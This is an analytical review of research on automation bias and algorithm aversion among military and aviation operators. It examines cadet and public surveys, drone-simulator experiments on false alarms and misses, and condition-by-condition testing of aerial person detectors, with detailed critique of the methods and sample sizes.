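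The paper has two different rates of automation bias because half of the advice was right, and this error is possible only after wrong advice. The public made 143 errors after about 796 wrong recommendations, or 18 per cent, and the cadets made 20 after about 258, or 8 per cent. The regression, which covers only wrong recommendations and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes to it, gives almost the same figures, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors.

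Even 18 and 8 per cent may be too low, because participants could switch harmfully only when their first answer was right and the advice was wrong. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice trials, the public had about 414 opportunities to do so and the cadets about 199. The error rates would then be 35 per cent for the public and 10 per cent for the cadets. This is only an illustration, since the practice trials were untimed and nothing was hidden, but the published percentages may well understate the gap between the groups.

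The aversion figures have a worse problem, which is that they probably include many people who were right from the start and whose answers the AI only confirmed. The AI gave the public correct advice about 796 times, so 718 cases of aversion would mean that people rejected roughly 90 per cent of it. By this method, a participant who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would score zero for automation bias and about 50 per cent for algorithm aversion.

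Any group that seldom switches answers will score a little under 50 per cent, as both groups did, so the similarity between 45.1 and 44.4 per cent is poor evidence that cadets and the public are equally averse to AI. Kahn and colleagues also report that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but the method of counting alone could produce that result. Calculating a true rate of aversion would require the number of trials in which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and the totals for aversion do not separate those trials from the rest. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

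Neither experiment measured omission errors. When participants received no advice, they had no second chance to answer, so there was no way to tell whether they had taken the lack of advice as reassurance.

### Telling people that a system is well tested

Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when they had read that the source was well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they had read that it was still being tested. They changed their answer about as often for an AI source (6.5 per cent) as for a human one (6.1 per cent). The 702 members of the public hardly responded to the note about testing, changing their answer in 11.7 per cent of trials for well-tested sources and 11.4 per cent for sources still being tested. In the full nine-country sample, the note increased how often people changed their answer after AI advice by only 1.7 percentage points, mostly among people who already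 trusted AI more than average.

These rates are uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about how often people switched. Its text gives overall rates of 11.6 per cent for the public and 6.5 per cent for the cadets, but its tables of descriptive statistics give 23 and 14 per cent. The tables are more likely to show the ordinary switching rate, because the 2022 survey also found a rate of 23 per cent across all its participants. The figures in the text are about half as large, possibly because they include only changes in one direction, though this is a guess. In both versions, cadets switched about 40 per cent less often than the public. The cadets' stronger response to well-tested sources is probably real too, but the exact figures of 8.5 and 4.6 per cent are doubtful.

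Kahn and colleagues interpret this response as well-calibrated trust. The response was reasonable, since the note was the only description of the source's quality that the cadets received. But trust is calibrated only if it follows a system's actual reliability, and here the well-tested AI was wrong as often as the other one. The experiment shows that cadets responded to a claim about reliability, but not that they could tell whether the claim was true.

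A better experiment would vary the claimed and actual reliability of the automated advice separately, let participants discover their mistakes, and measure how quickly they stopped believing a false claim.

The small difference between AI and human advice also raises doubt about whether the bias is named correctly. If people follow a mistaken analyst as readily as a mistaken algorithm, the problem is deference to advice in general, and training that deals only with AI may miss it. The overall switching rates suggest this, but they combine responses to right and wrong advice. Counting errors after wrong advice from the human analyst, as Kahn and colleagues did for the AI, would give a clearer answer.

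### Did training make the difference?

Defense One (2026) reported the study as evidence that West Point cadets can be trained to be more sceptical of AI. Kahn and colleagues favour that explanation but say they cannot prove it. They compared two groups, each surveyed once, and did not assign anyone to training, so other differences between the groups could also explain the result.

One obvious difference between the groups is skill. The public averaged 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing, while the cadets averaged 77 per cent. A person who cannot tell the aircraft apart loses little by following a source that is said to be well tested, so some of the public's apparent automation bias may have been a reasonable response to not knowing the answer.

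The gap between the groups remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores. However, five practice trials measure skill only roughly. Someone who can identify 70 per cent of aircraft will often get anywhere from two to five right. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of the effect of skill, and the rest can look like an effect of being a cadet.

If teaching about AI were the cause, one might also expect people with more background in AI to make fewer errors. The cadets had more background in AI (an average score of 0.41, against 0.25 for the public), but in the regression this score did not predict who followed wrong advice. This is some evidence against an effect of AI courses in particular, though other parts of military training, such as practice in making decisions under pressure, could still have helped.

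The three years between the surveys are another difficulty. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft from its wings and tail is no easier in 2025 than in 2022, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is sound, but attitudes to advice from an AI may still have changed. Chatbots came into everyday use between the two surveys, and many people have since caught one giving a confident wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues attribute some of the cadets' greater background in AI to this wider exposure. Cadets were more likely than the public to disagree that AI is more accurate than humans, and less likely to agree. It is hard to know how much of that difference is due to West Point and how much to the later date of the cadets' survey.

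Cadets may also have tried harder. West Point selects its students, and the 236 who finished the survey, out of 529 invited, were volunteers who earned a few bonus points in their course. All of them attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Surveying civilian students in the same year would remove the time gap, and testing the same cadets before and after the relevant courses would measure the effect of training more directly.

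### Can lay people stand in for operators?

Horowitz and Kahn gave several reasons for surveying the public. Relatively junior personnel, rather than national leaders, identify aircraft, and they saw no reason to think the public would perform this task differently from those personnel. Comparable samples of officials would have been hard to obtain in nine countries. The later survey weakens the assumption that the public would perform similarly, since cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as members of the public of similar age and education.

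Research on other tasks also suggests that lay samples exaggerate automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed studies of data analysis with explainable AI, which gives reasons for its recommendations. Five of the studies that found automation bias used paid crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others had experts do realistic versions of their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no automation bias all used experts on realistic tasks.

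Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, have little incentive to check the AI's recommendations. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways. In many of those that found bias, participants made predictions, which are harder to check than judgements about the present. Studies with more expert participants also tended to be more realistic, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of expertise and realism. Ziadeh and Knoche also count nine studies with automation bias but describe ten. None of the studies involved aircraft, where an expert may have only seconds to look.

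Military personnel can also err by trusting automated advice too little, although most critics of military AI expect them to trust it too much. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, tested a close replica of a real targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. One of them, Shereshevsky (2026), explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than from the software, but that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias.

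That result concerns approving strikes rather than identifying aircraft, and it compares responses to two sources of advice. Approving fewer strikes on AI advice is an error only if the AI's information was as good as the officers'. People could also approve too many strikes on advice from either source, and comparing the two would not reveal it. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that military personnel simply defer to machines. The stakes may matter as much as the training, because approving a strike that kills bystanders is a much more serious decision than labelling a picture.

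West Point cadets are also only stand-ins for operators. They are students training to be officers, and nothing in the study indicates that they identify aircraft for a living. An experienced operator would probably recognise more aircraft unaided, but might also have stopped checking the advice after months of finding it good. The survey results don't show which effect would be larger. Lay samples are an inexpensive way to find out which wordings and displays change people's behaviour, but an estimate of how often a team will follow wrong advice has to come from people who can do the job.

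Even then, a survey may give different results from watching people work. In a project published by the Australian Army Research Centre, researchers put participants through realistic simulations of ethical decisions on the battlefield. Their findings suggest that people sometimes ignore an AI aid's output entirely. In a survey like the cadets', someone who did this would keep every first answer and look the same as someone who had considered each recommendation and rejected it.

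## Simulator experiments with drone operators

In the survey experiments, participants judged one picture at a time and had no other tasks. In a simulator, people have to fly, watch instruments and respond to messages while the automation runs. Researchers can therefore record which advice operators accept and what they fail to notice. The researchers can also make the automation fail at any time without putting an aircraft at risk.

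### The false engine fire

The method goes back to studies of airline crews at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared crews who used a paper checklist during a simulated engine shutdown with crews who used one of two electronic versions. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, 75 per cent of the pilots followed it, while only 25 per cent of those with a traditional checklist shut down the wrong engine.

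These percentages probably describe very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) reports what appears to be the same simulation, in which twelve crews from one airline each flew a four-leg short-haul trip with one of the three checklists. If four crews used each checklist, 75 and 25 per cent would mean three crews and one. Even if the checklist made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in four. The experiment showed a way to catch people following false advice, but it was too small to estimate reliably how often they do so.

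The experiment compared more than computer and paper checklists. One electronic checklist required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, while the other sensed completed items and ticked them off itself. Some crews also performed steps from memory. Mosier and her colleagues concluded that memorised steps discourage crews from gathering information, as does a checklist that encourages them to rely on its own indications instead of the aircraft's. So a quick routine of any kind may produce some of what looks like deference to a machine.

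### The same events with and without an aid

*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes a larger experiment that measured omission errors against a proper baseline. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint, and responded when a gauge entered the red. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the monitor could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the monitor missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

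Students with the monitor overlooked an average of 2.44 (41 per cent) of the six events that it missed. Students without a monitor overlooked an average of 0.18 (3 per cent) of the same events. The events were therefore easy to notice, and the monitor's failure to report them accounts for nearly all of the difference. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 (65 per cent) of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

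Even so, students with the monitor did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. On the 88 events that the monitor handled properly, it raised the success rate from 82 to 94 per cent. Subtracting those events from the totals shows that the success rate on the 12 planted failures fell from about 99 per cent to 47. Assuming students behaved the same way at other failure rates, the monitor would lower the total score only if it failed on more than about one event in five. But the total counts all events equally, so a 5-point gain would not justify approving the monitor if the events it tends to miss are the dangerous ones.

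The students also underestimated the monitor. They thought that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. In a questionnaire, they would have seemed to trust it too little, yet they relied on it heavily enough to miss events that almost everyone else saw.

### False alarms and misses

Later experiments with simulated drones varied the kind of error as well as the number of errors. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, including some licensed pilots. Participants flew a drone on a multi-leg mission while searching for targets and watching for system failures, helped by automated aids of varying reliability.

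When an aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens explain this through compliance and reliance. An operator who has heard many false alarms responds to the next alarm slowly or not at all, so real failures go unattended. An operator whose aid tends to miss failures has to keep watching the gauges, which leaves less attention for navigating and searching. Misses can therefore worsen performance on a task that the aid has nothing to do with, which testers would overlook if they scored only how well the team handles system failures.

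Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested whether false alarms and misses affect operators differently only because false alarms are easier to notice. A false alarm interrupts the operator, whereas a miss may go unnoticed, so they made the two errors equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored a drone with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to false alarms or to misses. Both kinds of error lowered trust by a similar amount, but participants still complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the aid prone to false alarms. The difference in behaviour therefore doesn't depend on one error being easier to notice, or on people trusting one aid less than the other overall.

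Yamani describes this experiment in more detail in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*. His group at Old Dominion University ran it with NASA's support. One aid was always right, and three others were right 70 per cent of the time. Of those three, one was prone to false alarms, one was prone to misses, and one apparently made both errors. Participants trusted all three unreliable aids less than the perfect one, and their trust grew during the experiment only with the perfect aid.

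The asymmetry is not in itself a bias. Suppose each 70 per cent aid handles 100 encounters, 50 of which would end in a collision if nobody acted.

| Aid | Alarms that are right | Silences that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms (30 false alarms) | 50 of 80 (63%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Prone to misses (30 misses) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 50 of 80 (63%) |
| Mixed (15 of each) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |

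An operator with calibrated trust would comply less with the aid prone to false alarms and rely less on the aid prone to misses, as the participants did. They would show bias only if they adjusted more than the aids' accuracy justified, or if their distrust spread to the output that deserved trust. For example, an operator who stopped trusting the silence of the aid prone to false alarms would make unnecessary checks. According to Yamani's notes, false alarms lowered compliance more than misses did, and misses lowered reliance more than false alarms did, which leaves open some spread of distrust in both directions. Comparing behaviour with the accuracy of each kind of output would show how much of the change was excessive.

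A single trust score would not help with this, because it fell by about the same amount whichever error the aid made. Yamani also reports a mediation analysis, in which lower trust statistically explained part of the drop in compliance but not the drop in reliance. Perhaps operators decide whether to check a silent aid partly by how busy they are, regardless of how much they trust it.

### One unreliable drone among several

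Each of these experiments concerned a single aid. In a master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) examined whether an unreliable drone also affects how people treat a reliable one. Participants monitored two drones flying to goal locations while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. One drone was perfectly reliable, and the other was 60 or 90 per cent reliable, with errors that were either false alarms or misses.

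Participants trusted and used the perfectly reliable drone less when its partner had low reliability. Jackson takes this as evidence of system-wide trust. Participants therefore lost some of the reliable drone's benefit, and the performance results were consistent with this.

Fighter pilots behaved differently in a study by Lyons, Mator and colleagues, which Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*. Thirteen experienced pilots, some of them retired, flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each, they monitored four uncrewed jets, reported odd behaviour, and chose one jet to strike a ground target. One jet was unreliable in four of the scenarios, and all the jets worked perfectly in the other two. The unreliable jet did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others. The researchers also gave the jets different names and suggested that they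 had different capabilities, to see whether this would help pilots tell them apart, but it had no detectable effect.

Both experiments indicate that an unreliable drone causes problems for the operator beyond its own mistakes. In Jackson's study, operators made less use of a good drone, while the pilots in the other study reported a higher workload when dealing with the unreliable jet. The results differ on whether distrust spreads from an unreliable aircraft to a reliable one, and several differences between the studies could explain this.

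One possible reason is expertise. Fighter pilots routinely judge the performance of individual aircraft, and may be better at remembering which one made a mistake. The task may also have helped, because a pilot who has to choose one of four jets for a strike needs to compare them, whereas someone who watches two drones fly to their destinations has less reason to judge each one separately. The failure rate may matter too, since a drone that fails four times in ten constantly reminds an operator that this technology goes wrong.

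The small sample might also partly explain the difference. A simple paired comparison with 13 people has a good chance of detecting a drop in trust only if the drop averages about 0.85 standard deviations, which is a large effect. Repeated scenarios would have improved the odds somewhat, but the study could still have missed a moderate pull-down effect. It is good evidence against a large effect in experienced pilots but weak evidence against a small one. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was small and that other researchers need to replicate the findings.

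Having both groups do both tasks would separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task's demands. Researchers should also tell some participants that the drones share software and tell others that they do not, since those told the software is shared would have better reason to let one drone's faults lower their trust in another.

### Stated trust and actual use

Skitka's students underrated their monitor and still relied on it too much. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour among professional aviators in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. They tested 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours, at the Army's Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and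 managing resources. They could hand any task to automation, which was 70 per cent reliable in two of the five-minute trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two.

Ranes and colleagues define some of this field's terms differently. By "delegation" they mean switching on the automation unprompted, and by "compliance" they mean switching it on after a prompt, which appeared when performance on a task fell too low. Their "reliance" measures how long the automation stayed on, not whether the aviator checked it while it was silent.

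Aviators who said they generally trusted technology also gave the automation higher trust ratings after the trials. But neither measure predicted whether they would switch it on, accept a prompt or leave it running. The task and the workload were better predictors. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, compared with 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They accepted prompts more often when they reported a higher workload.

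With 17 people, a correlation between trust and use would have to be about 0.48 to be statistically significant in a simple test, so the study cannot rule out a moderate relationship. Even a correlation of that size would leave most of the variation in use unexplained, so testers cannot substitute a trust questionnaire for a record of what people do.

Delegation predicted how long aviators used the automation more strongly than accepting a prompt did, with coefficients of 0.309 and 0.193. Ranes and colleagues infer that people use automation for longer when they decide for themselves to engage it. The evidence that the two effects differ is not strong. Judging by the standard errors, and treating the estimates as independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time if the true effects were equal. Timing may also explain some of the gap, because an aviator can delegate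 a task at the start of a trial, while a prompt comes only after performance has dropped, which leaves less time for the automation to run. A fairer test of the effect of choice would assign some aviators to start the automation themselves and others to have it started for them at the same point in the trial.

The aviators also used the automation about equally at 70 and 90 per cent reliability. Five minutes may have been too short to notice the difference, especially with four tasks to do, so the similar use may not reflect poor calibration. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels good enough. That judgement may have been sensible, since scores were about one point higher for each 10 per cent increase in use of the automation. Reported workload was no lower with greater use, perhaps because the aviators kept supervising the tasks they had handed over.

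### Learning from delayed results

In most of these experiments, an operator who watched the other displays could soon discover an error. Operators who learn only the outcome of a whole mission find it harder to decide which part of the automation to trust. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game played by 26 adults, all of whom played video games. Each participant had five aircraft to divide between attacking an enemy aircraft carrier and defending their own. One AI adviser recommended how many to send on defence, and another how many to send on attack. Each participant played six games, making up to seven decisions in each before seeing the final score, with 30 seconds for each decision.

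Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defence. Participants did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as enemies arrived. The timing of attacks mattered less, yet after a bad game participants often delayed their attacks and left their defence unchanged. Parakh and Feigh conclude that people struggled to work out which decision had caused the loss, corrected the wrong one, and in effect blamed the wrong adviser.

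The change in behaviour is clear, but the explanation is less certain. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from how participants played and did not analyse the answers they had collected about trust in each adviser. A participant who held back attackers after a loss may have wanted aircraft in reserve and had no opinion about which adviser was at fault. Parakh and Feigh also acknowledge that the strategy they treat as best is only the one that scored highest in these games, and that participants who departed from the advice later saw different recommendations from those used as the standard.

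The order of the games causes a further problem. Losses were most common in the hardest games, and the game after a hard one was always easier. Participants could see the enemy's strength, so some may have changed their timing because they faced a weaker opponent, not because they had just lost. Comparing their timing after wins and losses at the same difficulty, with identical games following, would remove this doubt.

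If the effect is real, any kind of test that gives operators immediate feedback may overstate how well operators will calibrate their trust in service. Operators who learn after each trial whether an alarm was right have an unusually good chance to calibrate their trust, but a pilot who sends several uncrewed jets on a mission may learn only that the mission failed.

### How far the results apply outside the simulator

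The main strength of a simulator is that researchers can give two groups the same flight and change only one thing, as Skitka did by removing the monitor. They can then attribute a difference in behaviour to that change. They also know the true state of every event, so they can measure errors as a share of the opportunities to make them. Running the same experiments with real aircraft would mean deliberately exposing people to danger.

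The automation failures make these experiments informative but also unrealistic. Yamani describes the error rate of about 30 per cent in his group's earlier experiments as unrealistically high. As in the surveys, frequent failures give people good reason to doubt the automation, so these experiments probably understate how much people over-rely on a dependable system. Trust grew only with the perfect aid, so participants with the 70 per cent aids never came close to the confidence an operator might have after months without a fault.

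False alarms are a partial exception. Dangerous events are rare in service, so the proportion of alarms that are false may be at least as high there as in a simulator. Findings about lost compliance may therefore carry over to service better than findings about lost reliance, although alarms are much more frequent in a simulator.

Researchers use high failure rates because rare failures take too long to study. If an aid fails once in 1,000 encounters and an operator handles 60 encounters an hour, observing 100 failures takes almost 1,700 hours of simulator time. At a 30 per cent failure rate, it takes less than six hours. Researchers can instead let each person work with reliable automation for a long time and then introduce one failure. But each person then provides only one result, because the failure makes them more watchful. If 20 per cent of operators miss the failure with one design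 and 40 per cent miss it with another, researchers would need about 80 people for each design to detect the difference reliably. None of the drone experiments described here had that many participants in total.

The short sessions are a related limitation. The students in Skitka's experiment spent a little over an hour on their eight flights, and the Army aviators spent about 20 minutes on their four trials. Experiments this short can show that people neglect to check when they are busy, but not what happens after someone has supervised the same drones every day for a year.

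Many of the participants were students or other people who do not fly for a living, which may matter less than it did in the surveys. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and found complacency in both novices and experts who had several tasks to do at once, and simple practice did not overcome it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots used to highly computerised cockpits, and Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Knowing how to identify an aircraft helps an operator to reject a wrong label, as it probably helped the West Point cadets, but not if the operator has stopped looking, which long experience of reliable equipment may encourage. Tests with students could therefore overstate commission errors and understate omission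 errors.

Yamani's group has begun to address the problem of failure rates in a follow-up experiment for NASA on advanced air mobility, the planned use of increasingly autonomous aircraft to carry people and goods within and between cities and rural areas. Participants monitor highly reliable automation while entering data. The researchers want to find out whether a detection response task can measure changes in workload and in readiness to intervene. In this task, a person responds to a simple signal that recurs every few seconds, and slower responses suggest less spare attention.

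This approach provides many measurements from each person without requiring the automation to fail, so researchers can study systems as reliable as those in service. But an operator can respond quickly to a signal they expect every few seconds and still overlook a drone drifting off its route. The researchers would need to include at least one unexpected failure at the end of the session to check whether people with more spare attention are more likely to notice it.

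## Tests of the automation without an operator

In the simulator experiments, researchers chose when the automation would fail, but in service the errors come from the software itself. Testers can look for patterns in these errors before bringing in an operator. They run the software on recorded or simulated images whose contents they know, and count its errors under each set of conditions.

### How bias enters the software

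Most detectors learn what a person or a vehicle looks like from labelled images, so they work best on similar images. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that two widely used detectors scored 30 and 50 per cent lower on drone images than on ground-level ones. One reason, according to *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026), is that software trained on ground-level photographs learns to recognise a car by its wheels and a building by its front, which are not visible from directly above.

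Training on aerial images removes that problem but not the others. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* that vehicle detectors trained in one region can do poorly in another because road networks, city layouts, vehicle types, lighting, camera angle and resolution differ. Season and altitude can have the same effect. A detector trained on summer images taken from 60 metres may not recognise a person in snow from 120 metres. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, military developers may have no realistic training data because adversaries hide their equipment and tactics and actively mislead observers.

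Software can also learn the wrong feature from good images. The guidebook's example is a car that stops whenever it detects a certain shade of red, because that shade was enough to pick out the stop signs in its training data.

A detector can learn the errors of the people who labelled its training images. If labellers tend to overlook people in shadow, the detector learns to ignore people in shadow. If the same labellers also annotate the test images, the detector's misses will count as correct rejections, so the test will not reveal the problem.

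Developers use simulators to create rare or dangerous conditions, but simulated scenes are usually simpler than real ones. The guidebook recommends automatic domain randomization, in which a program varies the weather, lighting, terrain and sensor noise between scenes. It also warns that the randomization can introduce its own bias. For instance, if the program never produces low sun over water, neither the training nor the test will include it.

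The last source of bias is the objective, which is the score that the software learns to maximise. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes a common way of training software to recognise rare events. Developers make about half the training examples positive, then penalise false alarms more heavily than misses, which biases the software towards reporting nothing. They often have to reuse the few positive examples they have, so the software may learn the peculiarities of those examples. Similarly, a search drone that earned points for the area it covered per hour would learn to fly high and fast, which would raise its score but cause it to find fewer people.

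### Dividing the results by condition

The simplest test for bias is to calculate error rates separately for each condition. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, did this with three detectors for search-and-rescue drones. They used two sets of test images, both taken in clear daylight. HERIDAL has 337 people in high-altitude pictures of wilderness, and SARD has 1,097 people in lower-altitude pictures of actors posing as injured or lost. They altered the images to imitate nine conditions, each at three strengths. They set each detector's threshold on clear images and kept it fixed, because a search team could not readjust it every time the weather changed.

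The table gives recall, another name for the hit rate, for some of these conditions at their strongest on SARD.

| Condition | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| Rain | 78% | 84% | 86% |
| Sun glare on water | 63% | 65% | 67% |
| Firelit haze | 41% | 12% | 10% |
| Smoke | 30% | 32% | 39% |
| Dust | 16% | 5% | 6% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three detectors perform similarly in clear images, but in firelit haze one finds about four times as many people as the others. YOLOv11's recall averages 36 per cent over all nine conditions, but this average does not reflect its performance in rain or in low light. The results would also have been hard to predict from how poor the images look, since the smoke and dust images have almost the same contrast.

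The low-light images imitate dim dusk, with about 4.5 per cent of the original light. A badly placed threshold did not cause the failure, because a score that covers every possible threshold also fell to 1 per cent or less. Glare had a different effect, raising Faster R-CNN's false alarms on SARD from 33 to 655 across 862 images and lowering its recall by 25 percentage points. A tester who looked only at recall would have missed most of the change.

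All of these conditions are simulated, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani also ran YOLOv11 on 300 real drone images taken at dusk or at night. It found 2 of 759 people. That agrees with the simulated result, but the detector was trained on staged rescue scenes and the real images show city streets, so it might have missed many of the same people in daylight. The researchers had no daytime images of those streets to check this.

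The real images were more useful for testing a remedy, because a tester with only the simulated images would have reported considerable progress. After extra training on mildly darkened images, YOLOv11's recall in the strongest simulated darkness rose from zero to 19 per cent, but on the real night images it found only 4 people, up from 2.

A test can also create an apparent bias. When researchers tested YOLOv11 with strong motion blur, they scaled the blur to the size of the picture. It smeared each point across 100 pixels in the large HERIDAL images and 16 in the small SARD ones, although most people are about the same size in pixels in both. YOLOv11 found 0.3 per cent of people on HERIDAL and 48 per cent on SARD. The researchers acknowledge that altitude may not explain why it did so much worse on HERIDAL, whose images were taken from higher up.

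### Places and sensors not used in training

Test images tend to share clear daylight with training images, and they may also come from the same recordings. Neighbouring frames of a drone's video are nearly identical, so if developers divide the frames at random, the software is tested on almost the same pictures it was trained on. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, measured the effect on HIT-UAV, a set of 2,898 thermal images. With the published division into training and test images, a very small detector found 32.7 per cent of people. When they kept whole recordings out of the training data, it found 12.3 per cent and raised more false alarms.

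The dataset doesn't identify its recordings, so Venkat and Anjali inferred them from the frame numbers. They also call the comparison exploratory, because they had chosen one of the detector's settings using some of the images they later held out. That should have improved the detector's results on those images, and when they corrected the mistake, its recall fell further, to 10.4 per cent. YOLO11n, a standard and much larger detector, found 54.5 per cent of people in the held-out recordings. Venkat and Anjali don't report its recall with the published division, so we can't tell whether a stronger detector would lose as much recall.

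Some test sets contain copies of training images. In one modified release of HERIDAL, 66 of the 103 test images were copies, and locations that seemed to appear only in the test set were training locations under other names. Other releases may not have this problem.

A detector's false alarm rate also changes when it is moved to a new place. After removing the duplicates, Venkat and Anjali set YOLO11n's threshold at one location to give 0.5 false alarms per image, then tested it at other locations. It gave 0.87 per image, or 1.7 times the target. An earlier run with the same method exceeded the target more than threefold. The threshold had not changed, but the new terrain produced more high scores. Testers who measure an aid's error bias at one site therefore can't assume it will be the same at the next.

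Differences between datasets can be even larger. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* tested detectors that search for whatever object a user names. Their F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.53 at best on one set of aerial images and 0.12 on another. The second set had more crowded scenes, so the drop reflects both a new source of images and a harder task.

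Results from real searches suggest that the problem is serious. Venkat and Anjali report that Manzini and Murphy took a detector with 84 per cent recall on the HERIDAL dataset and ran it on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing hiker. It produced no useful leads, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes and rocks as people.

### Comparing groups

Testers can compare the automation's performance across groups of people or vehicles, as they do across weather and places. Most published work on people uses ground-level images. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), all eight pedestrian detectors missed children more often than adults. Seven of the eight missed women more often than men in one set of night-time images, but only one did in the matching daytime set. *FACET* (2023) found that a standard detector did worst on people with the darkest skin.

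Newer software may be less biased. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested YOLO11 on two sets of photographs and found no significant bias by perceived gender, ethnicity or skin tone. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites one earlier study that found slightly more missed detections for women and another that found no effect of gender.

These results may not carry over to aircraft. Skin tone can hardly matter when a person covers a few pixels, but size probably does, and children are smaller than adults from any angle. Clothing, posture and movement may matter more. In footage that Venkat and Anjali filmed from 117 metres, a walking person was among YOLO11n's 16 highest-scoring detections in up to 92 per cent of frames. For a person lying or sitting still in earth-coloured clothes, the equivalent figure was between 0 and 7.5 per cent across the two detectors they tested.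 They filmed at one site, and shot the walking and still clips on different days, so the exact figures mean little. But the detectors did worst with people who were still, and the injured hikers whom searchers most need to find are likely to be still.

Besides error rates, testers can compare how well a detector's confidence scores are calibrated in different environments. Scores are calibrated if they match the detector's accuracy, so that detections with a score of 90 per cent, for example, are right nine times in ten. Suppose a detector gives that score to 600 objects in desert and 100 in forest, and is right about 570 of the desert objects and 60 of the forest objects. It is right about 630 of the 700, or 90 per cent, so its confidence looks perfectly calibrated. In the forest, however, it is right only 60 per cent of the time, which an operator cannot tell from the displayed score.

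### How many trials each condition needs

Dividing results into groups leaves fewer trials in each. If software fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3 ÷ n

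After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. But if only 30 of those trials took place in haze, the failure rate in haze could still be almost 10 per cent.

Suppose the software never fails in clear air but fails in 5 per cent of hazy cases. The chance that all 30 hazy trials succeed is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. In about one test programme in five, testers would therefore record no failures and report a failure rate below 1 per cent. If half of all flights in service met haze, the real rate would be 2.5 per cent.

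Published tests often include few people from some groups. Only 5 of the 337 people in the HERIDAL test images are in the smallest size category. If a detector found all five, its true miss rate for people of that size could still be as high as 45 per cent.

To show a failure rate below 1 per cent in every condition, testers need 299 trials without a failure in each. Five levels of light, four kinds of weather, four types of terrain and three altitudes make 240 combinations, which would require 71,760 such trials. The Department of Defense puts the number of conditions and scenarios an autonomous system could meet at "billions to trillions". No programme can test them all, so testers have to decide which differences are likely to matter.

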